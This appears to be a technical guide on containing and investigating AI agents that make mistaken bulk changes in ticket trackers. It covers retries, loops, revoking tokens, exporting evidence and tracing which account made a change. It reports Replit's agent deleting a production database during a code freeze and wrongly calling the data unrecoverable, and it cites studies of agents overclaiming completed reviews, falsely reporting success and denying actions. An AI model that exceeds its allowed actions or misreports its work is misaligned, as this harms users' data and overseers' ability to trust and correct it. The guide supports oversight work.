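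Li proves that better reasoning can't solve the problem of slow requests, because after a timeout the agent can't tell whether its request never arrived or is still in progress. Suppose the agent always finishes the job within time *T* if the request never arrived, and search results lag behind the system's actual state by λ. If the original request goes through more than *T* + λ after the timeout, the agent will already have retried, creating a duplicate. The agent can avoid this only by not retrying or by waiting until the original can no longer succeed. Waiting is practical if the service promises a short maximum delay. When Li let the delay range from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour before checking still left duplicates in 16% of runs, and the runs took 50 minutes on average.

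Letting agents look up the result of an unprotected write can lead to more duplicates. Among the strongest models, 28% to 31% of the runs with these faults ended in a duplicate when a lookup was available, compared with 13% when it was not. Without a lookup, the agents usually asked a human operator instead, which kept the rate lower.

A more reliable remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent's software attaches to a request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the server returns the first result instead of repeating the action. When Li let every write accept such a key, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused a slow request's original key created a duplicate. The remaining duplicates occurred when an agent sent its first attempt without a key or changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1".

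*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ordinary program retries by resending the same request, but an agent's model writes the request again, perhaps in different words, so a key calculated from the text may no longer match. The software around the model should therefore assign one key to each intended action and reuse it for every retry.

The server also has to recognise the key. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open-weight models on twelve simulated business tasks in which the reply got lost. Blind retries caused duplicates in 53% of trials. Adding keys lowered this only to 45%, because the services recognised them in just three of the tasks. In another task, the database required unique entries, so it blocked the repeat without any key. A tracker could similarly refuse a second ticket with the same alert number.

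These keys don't help when two agents independently decide to create the same ticket, because their requests carry different keys. LaunchDarkly's key covers that case because it identifies the failure rather than the request.

Many programs resend failed requests automatically, without the model's involvement. In Li's experiment, turning this setting on cut the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. Teams should turn it off for requests that create tickets or add comments, unless those requests carry keys. Teams also can't rely on the agent's closing message to reveal duplicates. In the main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the 1,279 runs with a duplicate.

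All these rates apply to simulated runs in which a fault occurred, so they don't show how often a real tracker loses a reply or delivers a request twice.

### Loops between agents and automation rules

In a loop, each change triggers the next. Suppose an agent closes tickets that have had no customer reply for 90 days, while an older automation rule reopens any closed ticket that receives a comment:

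1. At 10:00 the agent reads WEB-340, closes it and posts a comment to explain why.
2. The rule detects a comment on a closed ticket and reopens WEB-340.
3. The reopening triggers the agent, which reads the ticket, finds no customer reply and closes it again with another comment.
4. The rule reopens it, and so on until a limit or a person stops one of them.

Two agents with conflicting instructions can also get stuck in a loop, repeatedly changing the same ticket. Each round may trigger more emails. Version checks don't stop the loop, because each write follows a fresh read. Idempotency keys don't stop it either, because every closure is a new action, not a retry. Stopping it requires a cap on how often an agent may change the same ticket, or a rule that ignores events caused by the agent.

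Published measurements of such loops in trackers are lacking. The closest evidence is Wang and colleagues' study of 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. The runs came from two public collections of mainly question-answering and programming tasks. The language model Claude read the full record of each run and followed a written protocol to note where the error entered, how it spread and how the agents responded.

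Errors occurred early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 42% of runs, the original error was a wrong decision despite adequate information, and in 26% an agent had made something up, such as a fact or a check it never performed. In 68 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on that evidence in only 7 of them.

An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agent usually made a new plan or retried. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief that caused the loop, so the loop returned in another form. An agent convinced that WEB-340 is abandoned might likewise notice that the ticket keeps being reopened and try to archive it instead. A fixed limit outside the model is safer than relying on the agent to notice the loop.

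No person systematically checked the study's labels, although Claude placed the error within one step of an existing human label in 59% of the 88 runs that could be compared. The human label marks the decisive mistake, which can come later than the original error. In 92 of the 95 runs, the agents changed nothing in a shared system. The findings help explain why retries and new plans fail, but they don't measure damage to tickets.

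At LaunchDarkly, Salem keeps separate ticket states for work that a person has declined and work that is waiting for a person to review it. The agents never reopen declined work, which also helps prevent loops. If both kinds of ticket shared one state, an agent could reopen a ticket that a person had declined or suppress a problem that nobody had reviewed.

### Two agents under Maya's name

Suppose ticket WEB-518 was on the lists of both of Maya's agents. The second agent read it at 14:03:10, while it was still open, and decided to raise its priority. The first agent closed it before the second made the change.

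| Time | Name in the item history | Change | Who made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:03:40 | Maya | Status: In progress → Closed | First agent |
| 14:04:05 | Maya | Priority: Medium → High | Second agent |

The history shows only the first three columns. From these, a colleague could conclude that Maya closed the ticket and then decided it was urgent, that one confused agent made both changes, or that Maya had begun to correct an agent's mistake by hand. The right repair is to reopen the ticket and keep the high priority, but someone who blames a single faulty agent might reverse both changes. The history also doesn't show the outdated read, because it records only writes.

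Both agents' calls appear under Maya's name, so a tool-call log can distinguish the agents only if it records the session as well as the user.

Sharing an account also weakens some of the defences. If both agents claim tickets by assigning them to the shared account, every claimed ticket is assigned to "Maya", and neither agent can tell its own claims from the other's. A rule that ignores events from that account would also ignore changes Maya makes herself. Version checks and idempotency keys still work because they don't depend on account names.

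LaunchDarkly's agents have the same problem on GitHub. A person had to authorise their connection, so the pull requests they open appear under that person's name. Where a separate account isn't available, a team can put a run ID in the "claimed by" field so that two agents with the same name can at least tell their claims apart.

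## Stopping the agents and saving the evidence

By the time someone notices the wrong closures in Maya's project, the first agent has been idle for almost two hours. It still needs to be stopped, because a scheduled run could start the cleanup again. Her second agent may also still be working, and automation rules may still be reacting to the closures. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then take further actions based on it. People should therefore stop the agents before working out what happened.

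### The first hour

In most trackers, this order makes sense:

1. Stop the session that made the changes, using the stop control in the agent's software, and note the time. This affects nobody else's work and usually leaves the transcript intact.
2. Cancel queued messages, scheduled runs and sub-agents, which are helpers that the main agent starts for part of a job. Any of them could carry on with the cleanup after the main session stops.
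3. Revoke the agent's token or disconnect it from the tracker. The tracker will then refuse new requests made with that token, even from a session that nobody has found. Take a screenshot of the connected-app list first, because the entry may disappear along with the connection.
4. Suspend the automation rules that react to the changes, such as a rule that emails the customer when a ticket closes. Otherwise they will keep spreading the mistake, and later they may react to the repair as well. Keep a list of the suspended rules, because new tickets will miss them in the meantime.
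5. Tell colleagues not to repair tickets by hand yet. Someone who reopens 40 tickets adds 40 more changes to sort out, and may set a ticket to "In progress" when it used to be "Blocked". If a ticket can't wait, they can reopen it and add it to a shared list.

If the session doesn't stop within a minute or so, the next step should be to revoke the token. Yue typed three orders to stop while her agent kept deleting emails. A draft playbook from AI Investigations (2026) always puts revocation first. It then recommends suspending the agent's process instead of killing it, which preserves the computer's memory as evidence.

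Revoking an agent's access may not stop all changes immediately. The tracker may keep processing a bulk job it has already accepted, and a slow request can succeed after the agent has stopped waiting for it, as in Li's experiment. Someone should record the time of the last change and check for new ones several minutes later.

### Why closing the chat window may not stop the agent

A chat window displays a session that may be running on another computer. What happens when the user closes it depends on where the agent's software runs. Anthropic documents these differences for Claude Code:

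| Type of session | After the user closes the window or disconnects |
|---|---|
| Cloud session | Keeps running, even with the laptop closed |
| Ordinary session in a terminal or code editor | Stops |
| Background session on the user's own machine | Keeps running after its overview window closes |
| Local session that the user steers from a phone | Keeps running while it stays open on the machine |

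Typing "stop" may not stop an agent immediately. According to Anthropic, a message sent while Claude is working in a cloud session waits in a queue until the model reads it. Anthropic reclaims the session's computer after a period of inactivity. This ends any sub-agents and commands still running there, but a task that the agent started through a connector may continue.

Another feature lets Claude watch a pull request and respond to new comments and failed tests. Its replies appear under the user's GitHub name, labeled as coming from Claude Code. Anthropic warns that these replies can trigger other workflows, including some that deploy infrastructure. To stop the replies, the user has to turn the feature off or tell Claude to stop watching.

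Changing the user's password is also an unreliable way to stop an agent. Reco, a security vendor, points out that a password reset often leaves the agent's token valid, and that disabling the account of the person who installed the integration may not stop it either. The administrator needs to revoke the token itself.

### Revoking a token that other work uses

If only Maya's agents use a token, revoking it causes little disruption. Her second agent loses access partway through its job, and she has to sign in again later. The decision is harder with a shared service account, because other systems may depend on the same token. Zenity, another security vendor, says that one of the questions a team has to answer quickly is what else will break.

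Suppose the agent shares its token with a program that turns about 30 customer emails an hour into tickets. An agent closing 60 tickets a minute, as Maya's did, could close 600 more during a ten-minute discussion. Revoking the token for an hour would delay about 30 emails, provided the mail program keeps the ones it can't deliver. The administrator should revoke it at once, especially if each closure sends a customer a message.

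If the agent has stopped and no new changes have appeared, the administrator has time to create a separate token for the mail program and test it before revoking the old one. They should still finish this the same day, because a forgotten scheduled run could use the old token.

When the other work is too important to interrupt, the administrator may be able to block only the harmful function. For an incident with duplicate tickets, agent-axiom's *Incident Response Playbook for Agent Systems* recommends freezing the tool that creates tickets or requiring approval for each use. A team could do the same with the tool that changes a ticket's status. This works only if the agent has to go through the connector, because an agent that holds the token itself could send requests straight to the tracker's API.

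### What to export before any repair

The team should save the records before repairing the tickets, because repairs can erase evidence of what happened. Under traditional incident plans, teams look for evidence in system logs and disk images, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. A team following such a plan could miss the agent's session transcript.

| Record | What to save | Why to save it now |
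|---|---|---|
| Session transcript | The request, messages, tool calls and results, including those of sub-agents | A user can delete it, and some repairs discard it |
| Connected-app list | Each app, its account, its scopes and the date of consent | Revocation may remove the entry |
| Tool-call log | Each call with its inputs, result, time and session | It may exist only on one laptop |
| Audit log | All events from the day before the first wrong change onwards | Old events expire |
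| Item histories | The full history of every ticket that might be affected | Deleting a ticket usually deletes its history |
| Current state of the tickets | All fields, comments and links, with the time of export | Colleagues keep changing the tickets |

The export should cover more than the suspected mistakes, which in Maya's case means all 764 changes under her name. It should also record the current state of the tickets, because the team will compare it with their state just before each repair to avoid overwriting new work.

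AI Investigations recommends first saving the evidence that will disappear soonest, starting with the live session, and recording times in UTC along with who did what. It also recommends hashing each file. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so a later mismatch shows that the contents have changed.

Transcripts need particular care because deleting a Claude Code cloud session permanently removes its data, according to Anthropic. If a session has been compacted, copying it to a terminal leaves out the older messages, which may include the request that started the cleanup. Those messages remain readable in the cloud session.

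Audit logs are available only for a limited time. According to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*, enterprise owners can view the activity of Copilot, GitHub's own agent, for the last 180 days. Events from 7 October 2026 would therefore no longer be visible after early April 2027. Some enterprises can also stream copies of Copilot's requests and responses as they occur, but this feature is in public preview, and GitHub shortens long records to fit a 1 MB limit.

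GitHub's 180-day retention period doesn't apply to other trackers, so an administrator using Jira, Linear, ServiceNow or any other system should check the period on the organisation's own plan on the first day. The agent's transcript and the connector's log may have different retention periods, and the shortest of them all sets the deadline for the export.

### OpenAI's missing audit-log entries

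An audit log can also have gaps well within its retention period. In November 2025, OpenAI split one large service behind its API platform into several smaller ones. One of the new services lacked a setting it needed to publish audit-log events. The service kept working, but the log lost the events from every function that had moved there.

OpenAI did not notice the problem for about three months. A separate fault had disrupted monitoring of the log, and there was no alarm for a drop in the number of events. After customers reported it, OpenAI opened an incident at 16:47 Pacific time on 19 February 2026 and deployed a fix at 19:04.

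The fix restored logging only for new events. The gap affected 18 types of event, including the creation, change and deletion of API keys, service accounts, projects and users. The next day, OpenAI asked Microsoft for detailed database change logs from its cloud service, Azure, but none were available. OpenAI's own systems had not kept a complete history of changes either. On 22 February, OpenAI began to rebuild what it could from its remaining data.

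The rebuilt events lacked the actor field, which shows the user or API key responsible and, for changes made in a signed-in session, details such as the IP address. OpenAI had not recorded this information anywhere else, so it is lost. For six types of update, OpenAI could rebuild only the latest change to each item. If someone had changed a project's settings in December, January and February, the restored log would show only the February change.

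OpenAI advised affected customers to consult their own identity and change-management logs. It has since added alarms for unexpected drops in each type of event and is adding actor details to its database as a second source. The same kind of gap in a tracker would be especially damaging after a bulk mistake. The tracker's current database would still show that 600 tickets are closed, but not which account closed them or what their status was between two changes.

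On the day of an incident, a team can test a log for gaps by looking for actions that someone remembers taking. Maya remembers closing four tickets one at a time, so the administrator can look for those closures in any log that should contain them. If they are missing, the absence of other entries from that log doesn't prove that no other changes were made.

### Replit's agent and the data it called unrecoverable

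In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted the entire database during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. He had told the agent eleven times in capitals not to make changes. The database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr. SaaStr had not realised that the development version and the live app shared a database.

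When Lemkin then asked about recovery, the agent said it had destroyed every version of the data and that Replit's rollback function did not cover databases. On 19 July, Lemkin posted that the rollback had worked after all, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs galore* (2025).

The correct answer was already in Replit's public introductory documentation, where The Stack found a description of a rollback to an earlier checkpoint that included database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said on 20 July that the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documents, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. A Replit spokesperson later said in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* that the agent had hallucinated its answer, and that Replit now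 makes it search the documentation.

Lemkin called the agent's behaviour lying, while Replit says the agent lacked information. Either way, he could have given up on data that still existed. He told Fortune (2025) that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's claim. When an agent says data can't be restored, people should check the maker's documentation or ask its support staff before rebuilding the data by hand.

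The rollback could also destroy evidence. According to the documentation quoted by The Stack, it discarded the conversation with the agent along with the later changes. Anyone who rolled back before exporting the transcript could have recovered the data but lost the record of how it disappeared.

### How much an agent's explanation is worth

Under pressure from Lemkin, the agent also wrote a confession saying it had "panicked" and made "a catastrophic error in judgment", Tom's Hardware reported. Lemkin asked it to rate the severity of its actions on a 100-point scale. SaaStr's own account of the cause then repeated the claim that the agent "panicked" after its database queries came back empty. A log could confirm that the queries came back empty before the deletion, but not that the agent panicked. An accusing question also invites an apology, whatever the cause. Goedecke, a software engineer,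 calls forcing a model to admit its mistake "a really bad idea" in *Do not yell at the language model*.

Research gives some support for both trusting and doubting a model's explanations of its decisions. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that asking a model to explain a decision can influence the decision itself, and that a model may give a coherent but false reason because it tends to agree with the user. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested 18 models and found that their explanations helped predict their behaviour, and did so better than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. This suggests that a model has some information about itself that outsiders lack. But this evidence concerns how models reach decisions, and doesn't show whether they can accurately recount a long run of actions.

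The evidence is worse for agents' accounts of their own actions. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on five kinds of review, such as turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief, and compared each agent's final response and saved report with its tool calls. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left some files unopened, even though reading one distinctive line was enough for a file to count as opened. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent claimed a full review or didn't disclose the gap. These rates may not carry over to a cleanup, because another AI model judged the wording of the reports and the tasks involved reading files rather than changing tickets.

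Agents can misreport changes too. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that agents in simulated customer service falsely claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 48% of failed retail tasks. The rate was 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Agents may also deny actions they took. In a security test in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), one agent reported that a suspicious file had never run, but independent logs showed that it had run 19 times.

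An agent's explanation can still be a useful lead. In the options-data project, the agent that deleted 55,550 files alerted its developer itself. AI Investigations advises securing the evidence before asking an agent why it acted, because the answer can contaminate the record and people's memory of events. An investigator can then disconnect the agent from the tracker and ask it neutral questions, such as "Which search produced the list of tickets?"

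The investigator can then test the answer against the exported histories, which show each ticket's last update before it was closed. Suppose Maya's agent replies that it closed only tickets with no update in 90 days. If 80 of the 600 tickets had comments from the week before closure, the explanation is wrong for those 80. A new search in the tracker won't settle this, because the closures themselves count as recent updates.

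## What each system records about who made a change

An item history lists a name for every change, but the same name can appear on edits made by a person, an agent or an automation rule. To attribute a change, an investigator ideally knows who requested it, which agent made it and in which session. Few systems keep all of this in one place. Jira's item history often shows only the person's name, while GitHub's audit log can link a change to a particular agent session.

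### Rovo in Jira

The clearest description of Jira's problem is Atlassian's *When a Rovo agent updates a Jira issue, the change history shows*, report AUTO-2432 on the company's public tracker. In a test that takes about a minute, a user opens a ticket with 5 story points (an estimate of effort), asks Rovo to change them to 3, clicks "Accept" and opens the History tab. The new entry has the user's name and looks exactly like a manual edit. The customer had expected it to name the Rovo agent and add "on behalf of" the user.

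Custom agents have the same problem, even if a team has named them. Every Rovo agent has a profile in the company's directory, according to Atlassian's *Rovo agent permissions and governance*, but Jira doesn't use that profile as the acting account when the agent edits a field. In July 2026, AUTO-2432 still listed no workaround.

In a March post titled *Does JIRA store ROVO as a User in the History?*, Freeman (2026) asked Atlassian's community forum which name appears after Rovo makes a bulk update. An experienced user replied that the history shows the person who gave the instruction in the chat. The organisation's audit log showed when people had invoked Rovo, but not the specific changes it made. An administrator could therefore tell that someone used Rovo at 14:00, but not which of the tickets that closed at 14:03 Rovo had closed.

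The reply mentioned one exception, which is that an automation can post a comment under the agent's own profile. Comments don't appear in the History tab, so an investigator who exports only the histories could miss the one place on a ticket that names the agent.

Jira does keep a fuller record of what an agent did on a ticket. According to Atlassian's *Collaborate on work items with AI agents*, the activity appears on the ticket and in the user's Rovo chat history, but only that user can see it until they share the output. If Maya had used Rovo for her cleanup, a colleague who opened one of the 600 tickets would have seen her name and no sign of an agent. Maya herself would have to open the activity and save it for the investigation.

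### Agents inside automation rules

When an automation rule changes a ticket, the history shows the rule's actor. This is a user called "Automation for Jira" by default, according to Atlassian's *What is a flow actor?* ("flow" is Atlassian's newer word for a rule). Anyone who can edit a rule can make themselves its actor, and an app administrator can choose any person. So a change listed under "Maya" might have come from a rule that an administrator set up under her name last year, not from Maya or either of her agents.

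The default name, "Automation for Jira", can also mislead. As the reply to Freeman explained, a rule that uses a Rovo agent takes the agent's answer as input and then makes the change itself. The same name can therefore appear whether a rule closes every resolved ticket the same way or depends on a language model's output for each one. To find out which, an administrator has to open the rule and its log of past runs.

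A third account may be involved when the agent looks something up. In Atlassian's *Rovo agent invoked by manual trigger/playbook*, a customer describes a rule that was set to act as the person who triggered it. The rule posted the agent's answer as a comment, which contained a link to a Confluence page that this person wasn't allowed to open. The customer reported this as a bug, but Atlassian replied that it was intended. Automations often run with no user present, so the agent always has the permissions of the "connection user", whose account connects the agent to the rule. An agent can therefore read information under one account and have its answer posted under another, and the history shows only the account that posted it. This matters to an investigator working out how an agent chose its tickets, because the agent may have seen projects that the person who triggered it couldn't see.

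### Outside assistants connected to Jira

Outside assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT leave a clearer record than Atlassian's own Rovo if they connect through Atlassian's MCP server. The item history still shows the user, but the audit log has an entry for every tool call. Administrators can find these entries by opening the audit log under Insights in Atlassian Administration and filtering for "Rovo MCP User Actions". Atlassian now lists this logging as available on all plans, although Defra told teams in its guidance to use Guard Premium to get it. An organisation can check whether it has the logging by looking for a recent call in its own audit log.

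Atlassian doesn't list a session ID or the assistant's name among the contents of a log entry. If Maya's two agents call the same tool, their entries may differ only in the time and any detail the log gives about the action.

The log also records only some of the users who connected an assistant. For organisations with the Guard Standard plan, it shows the first user who authorises the MCP app, but Atlassian notes that later users do not appear. If a colleague connected before Maya, the log has no entry for her connection, so a missing entry doesn't show that she never connected. Using an API token can keep her name out of the log altogether, but an administrator can turn off API token sign-in for the MCP server so that each user has to connect through OAuth.

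### How far separate agent accounts have changed Jira's records

Separate accounts for Rovo agents were still in early access in April and May 2026, according to Atlassian's *What's New in Rovo Agents* update for those months. In October, Atlassian announced its wider scheme of agent identities along with the Agentic Multiplayer Protocol (AMP), which sets rules for how agents take part in its products. Atlassian promises a full audit trail whether an agent has its own account or runs as a user, but the announcement doesn't describe what the entry in a ticket's history looks like.

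An agent with its own account should appear in the history under that account's name. An agent that runs as a user probably still appears as that user, and this is the more common case to plan for, since Atlassian describes it as the default. The customer in AUTO-2432 wanted more than optional accounts: every change by Rovo should be identifiable without any configuration.

Giving an agent its own account also doesn't add its name to changes it made earlier. If a team made the switch on 12 October, a search for the agent's name will miss its work from September, so the investigator needs to know the date of the switch.

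### Copilot and other agents on GitHub

GitHub keeps better records of its own agent, Copilot. Three fields in the audit log are especially useful:

- `actor_is_agent` is true if an agent performed the action.
- `user` names the person who started it. GitHub's *Enterprise AI Controls & agent control plane now generally available* (2026) describes this as the person on whose behalf the agent acts.
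- `agent_session_id` identifies the session. GitHub includes it only when the event results from an agent session, so some of the agent's events may lack it.

An administrator can also look up agent sessions by the person who started them. GitHub's *Discover and manage agent activity with new session filters* (2026) announced a search by user, repository and status. For an incident like Maya's, this search would show all her sessions in one repository, including any still queued.

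GitHub lists Copilot as the author of every commit (a saved set of code changes) that its cloud agent makes, and the person who assigned the task as the co-author. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* says that each commit message also contains a permanent link to the session's logs, where a reviewer can see why the agent made the change.

These records are less useful for tickets than for code. GitHub's example of an agent event is creating a pull request, and audit logs tend to focus on administrative and security events. Before relying on these fields after a ticket cleanup, a team should check whether closing an issue creates an audit-log entry. The issue's timeline will show the acting account either way.

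Copilot can also run on a developer's machine, in a code editor or at the command line. GitHub can collect the prompts, responses and tool calls from those sessions too, but only for enterprises with managed users, whose accounts the enterprise controls, and only if an administrator turns collection on. The enterprise can then stream the data to its own storage or request it afterwards, but a request covers only the last 48 hours. If an agent closed the wrong issues at 4 p.m. on Friday and someone noticed at 9 a.m. on Monday, 65 hours later, the session record would be available only if the enterprise had streamed it.

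Other companies' agents may use a developer's own token, and then the audit log shows the developer as the actor. For an action outside GitHub's website, though, the log also records how the user or program signed in, according to GitHub's *About token data in the audit log for an enterprise*. The `programmatic_access_type` field gives the type of sign-in, such as a personal access token or an OAuth token. The `hashed_token` field contains a hash of the token, which is the same for every action with that token. An investigator who knows that an agent made one change can copy the hash from that entry and search for every other event that has it.

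This separates the agent from the developer only if they used different tokens. A developer who types commands in a terminal and then lets an agent run the same command-line program may be using one stored token for both. Many entries also have a `user_agent` field, listed throughout GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization*, which normally names the program that sent the request. But that might be the same command-line program in both cases, and a program can set the field to any name.

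### Linear's two kinds of sign-in

In Linear, the integration's developer decides in advance whether an agent's changes appear under the user's name or the app's. By default, anything an agent does with a user's OAuth token appears to come from that user. If the developer adds `actor=app` to the sign-in page's URL, the token belongs to the app instead, and the app's name appears on everything it does, including new issues, comments and status changes. Linear's *OAuth actor authorization* recommends this for agents and service accounts.

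The setting is tied to the sign-in and its token, so changing it for an agent that is already connected requires a new sign-in. The assistant's developer normally controls the address, so a user like Maya may have no way to choose.

If an app using `actor=app` closes 600 issues, Linear's history will show which app closed them but may not show who asked for it. The app can supply a person's name, which Linear displays as "Mark (via Application)", but Linear describes this only for creating issues and comments. The name is plain text and was designed for people who have no Linear account, so it is only as reliable as the app that supplies it.

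### Agents with their own identity

A shared identity can hide more than one participant. In an example from Okta's *Securing the agentic enterprise*, an agent queries a company database through a service account. The database's log records the service account and the name of the function it called, but not the employee who started the task or the sub-agent that ran the query. Okta has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells identity software, but the same would happen in a tracker whose agents all share one token.

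For cloud systems, AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* recommends giving agents separate identities that can't take on a person's role. This keeps the logs unambiguous and stops a badly configured agent from acquiring a person's permissions. AWS's main record is CloudTrail, a log of calls to its services. An agent that runs commands with an engineer's credentials appears there as the engineer. If the agent instead takes on a role (a temporary identity with its own permissions), its software can choose a session name that appears in the log entries. Including the run ID in that name would link each call to a run.

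Claude Tag is a version of Claude that a whole team can use from a shared channel. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* describes a distinct identity for each private channel. An administrator can revoke that identity once to remove Claude's access everywhere the identity was used, instead of searching through dozens of personal accounts.

But this gives up the safety advantage of acting as the user. A channel member who can't open a code repository can ask Claude to read it, if the channel's profile allows it. Anthropic calls this arrangement unusual but considers it necessary for agents that work for a team. If the same approach applied to tickets, an employee who isn't allowed to close them could ask the agent to do it. The tracker's record would then need to show who asked, because that person's own permissions would no longer limit the damage.

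### A token that names both the person and the agent

Atlassian's chief executive, Mike Cannon-Brookes, dislikes records that name only the tool. He told Fortune that a program is wrong to report that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, made an edit when a person was using it. "That's ChatGPT on behalf of Mike," he said. He wants responsibility to stay with the user, so that nobody can use "the AI did it" as an excuse (Ang, 2026, *‘The accountability is with Mike’*).

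This is a reasonable view of responsibility, but it doesn't help someone decide which of 614 closures to reverse. Maya may be accountable for all of them, but the 14 she made herself should stay, so the record needs to name both her and the agent.

A standard format for this has existed since January 2020. RFC 8693, from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, describes how a program can exchange one token for another. For an agent, the exchange could work like this:

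1. Maya signs in, and the agent's software receives a token that identifies her.
2. The software sends this token to the authorisation server, the system that issues tokens, together with another token that identifies the agent.
3. The server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Maya.
4. If so, it issues a new token with two names in it. The `sub` (subject) field names Maya, and the `act` (actor) field names the agent.
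5. The agent attaches the new token to its requests. The tracker can then check whether the request is allowed and record both names.

The central part of the new token might look like this:

`{"sub": "maya", "act": {"sub": "cleanup-agent"}}`

RFC 8693 calls this delegation. It also allows impersonation, in which the new token names only Maya and the tracker can't tell the agent from her. If the cleanup agent hands part of the job to a sub-agent, another exchange can put the sub-agent in the `act` field and nest the cleanup agent inside it. The tracker should base permission checks only on Maya and the current agent, since the earlier agents are listed only for information.

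The format solves only part of the problem. The tracker has to copy the agent's name from the token into its history, or colleagues will still see just "Maya". The `act` field identifies the agent but not the session, so the token or the request also has to include a run ID. And an agent on Maya's laptop might find her ordinary login there and use it instead of the token with both names.

Some commercial login services already support parts of this. Okta's Auth0 records an `agent_id` when it issues a token for an agent, including through an on-behalf-of exchange. An administrator could use these records to see which agents received tokens in Maya's name that afternoon, but not what the agents then did with those tokens. If an agent closed all 600 tickets with one token, the login service's log would have a single entry, for issuing that token.

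A 2025 IETF draft, *OAuth 2.0 Extension: On-Behalf-Of User Authorization for AI Agents*, proposed naming the agent in the original sign-in request. Maya would see which agent she was approving, and the resulting token would identify both her and the agent. The draft was a proposal by individual engineers, not an adopted standard.

Trackers could show which app made a change without waiting for a new standard. In an ordinary OAuth sign-in, the tracker already has a record of the app it is giving the token to, so it could write "Maya via Claude" in the history. This would have distinguished Maya's 14 closures from the agent's 600, but not her two agents from each other if both ran in the same app.

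### Checking a system and comparing the records

Documentation can lag behind a product, and ServiceNow, Salesforce and other systems each record who made a change in their own way. A team can test any of them on a spare ticket. Someone makes one change by hand, one through each connected agent and one through an automation rule, noting the time of each. An administrator then finds the changes in the item history and the audit log and records which fields differ. If an agent's entry is identical to the manual one, the team will have to infer the author from other evidence.

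The table compares the main routes covered here. Where it lists no session link, the agent's own software may still have a transcript.

| System and route | Default acting account | Field that reveals an agent | Link to the session | Known gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jira, Rovo chat | The user | None in the item history | Activity on the ticket, visible only to the user until shared | Audit log showed invocations but not specific changes (March 2026) |
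| Jira, automation rule | "Automation for Jira" | None in the item history | The rule's log of past runs | An administrator can make any person the actor |
| Jira, outside assistant through MCP | The user, or the API token's account | Audit-log entry for each tool call | None listed | Two agents under one user can look alike |
| GitHub, Copilot cloud agent | Copilot | `actor_is_agent` | `agent_session_id`, and a link in each commit | Some events have no session ID |
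| GitHub, agent with a person's token | The person | None, though `hashed_token` identifies the token | None | The person and the agent may share a token |
| Linear, default sign-in | The user | None in the actor's name | None | The agent's changes look like the user's |
| Linear, `actor=app` | The app | The app's name | None, unless the app adds one | The requester's name may be missing from edits and closures |
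| AWS CloudTrail | The identity whose credentials the agent uses | The name of the agent's role, if it has one | The role's session name, if it contains a run ID | An agent with an engineer's credentials looks like the engineer |

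## Separating agent changes from human ones under the same account

When a person and an agent both use Maya's account, the item history shows "Maya" on every line, so an investigator has to attribute each change separately. *Evaluating a bot detection model on git commit messages* (2021) describes the same difficulty with software bots. Some contributors behaved partly like people and partly like bots, so the researchers suggested classifying each activity as human or bot, rather than each contributor.

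It makes sense to start with the strongest evidence and use weaker evidence only for the changes that remain:

1. List every change the account made, with the ticket, field, old value, new value and time. The list should start before the first suspected change and end after the last. Maya's has 764 lines, for 614 closures and 150 priority changes.
2. Look for direct identifiers, such as a session, a client application, a token or an IP address.
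3. Match the changes to the agents' tool calls by ticket, field, new value and time.
4. For changes that are still unexplained, look at behaviour, such as their spacing and order, repeated wording and the time of day.
5. Ask the person about whatever is left.

The investigator should note which step showed whether the agent or a human made each change. If a log later turns out to have a gap, the team can then recheck only the changes attributed using that log.

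### Direct identifiers

A session ID is the strongest identifier because it matches one run of one agent. The name of a client application is nearly as good if Maya uses that application only through an agent, though it can't distinguish two agents in the same application. A token is useful only if she doesn't also use it for her own work.

An IP address helps distinguish the agent's changes from Maya's if the agent runs in its maker's cloud, because its requests then come from a different address than her browser's. If the agent runs on her laptop, both use the same address. Most of these checks fail if the agent clicks in her own browser, because its changes then reach the tracker through the same program, sign-in and address as hers.

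Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes a similar problem in an invented case. An agent emails documents from an account that a person may also have used. The company's mail server shows four emails with attachments, but the agent's log lists only three. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have sent it. The log's valid digital signature can't reveal an email that the log never listed. Zhao leaves the question open until another record settles it, such as the mail server's identifier for the program that sent the email.

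### Matching tool calls to history entries

A match pairs a request in the tool-call log with its result in the item history. In the example below, both agents changed WEB-518, as before, and Maya closed WEB-77 by hand.

| Tool-call log | Item history | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14:03:37, first agent: set WEB-518 status to Closed | 14:03:40, WEB-518: In progress → Closed | Match |
| No call | 14:03:52, WEB-77: Open → Closed | No match |
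| 14:04:02, second agent: set WEB-518 priority to High | 14:04:05, WEB-518: Medium → High | Match |

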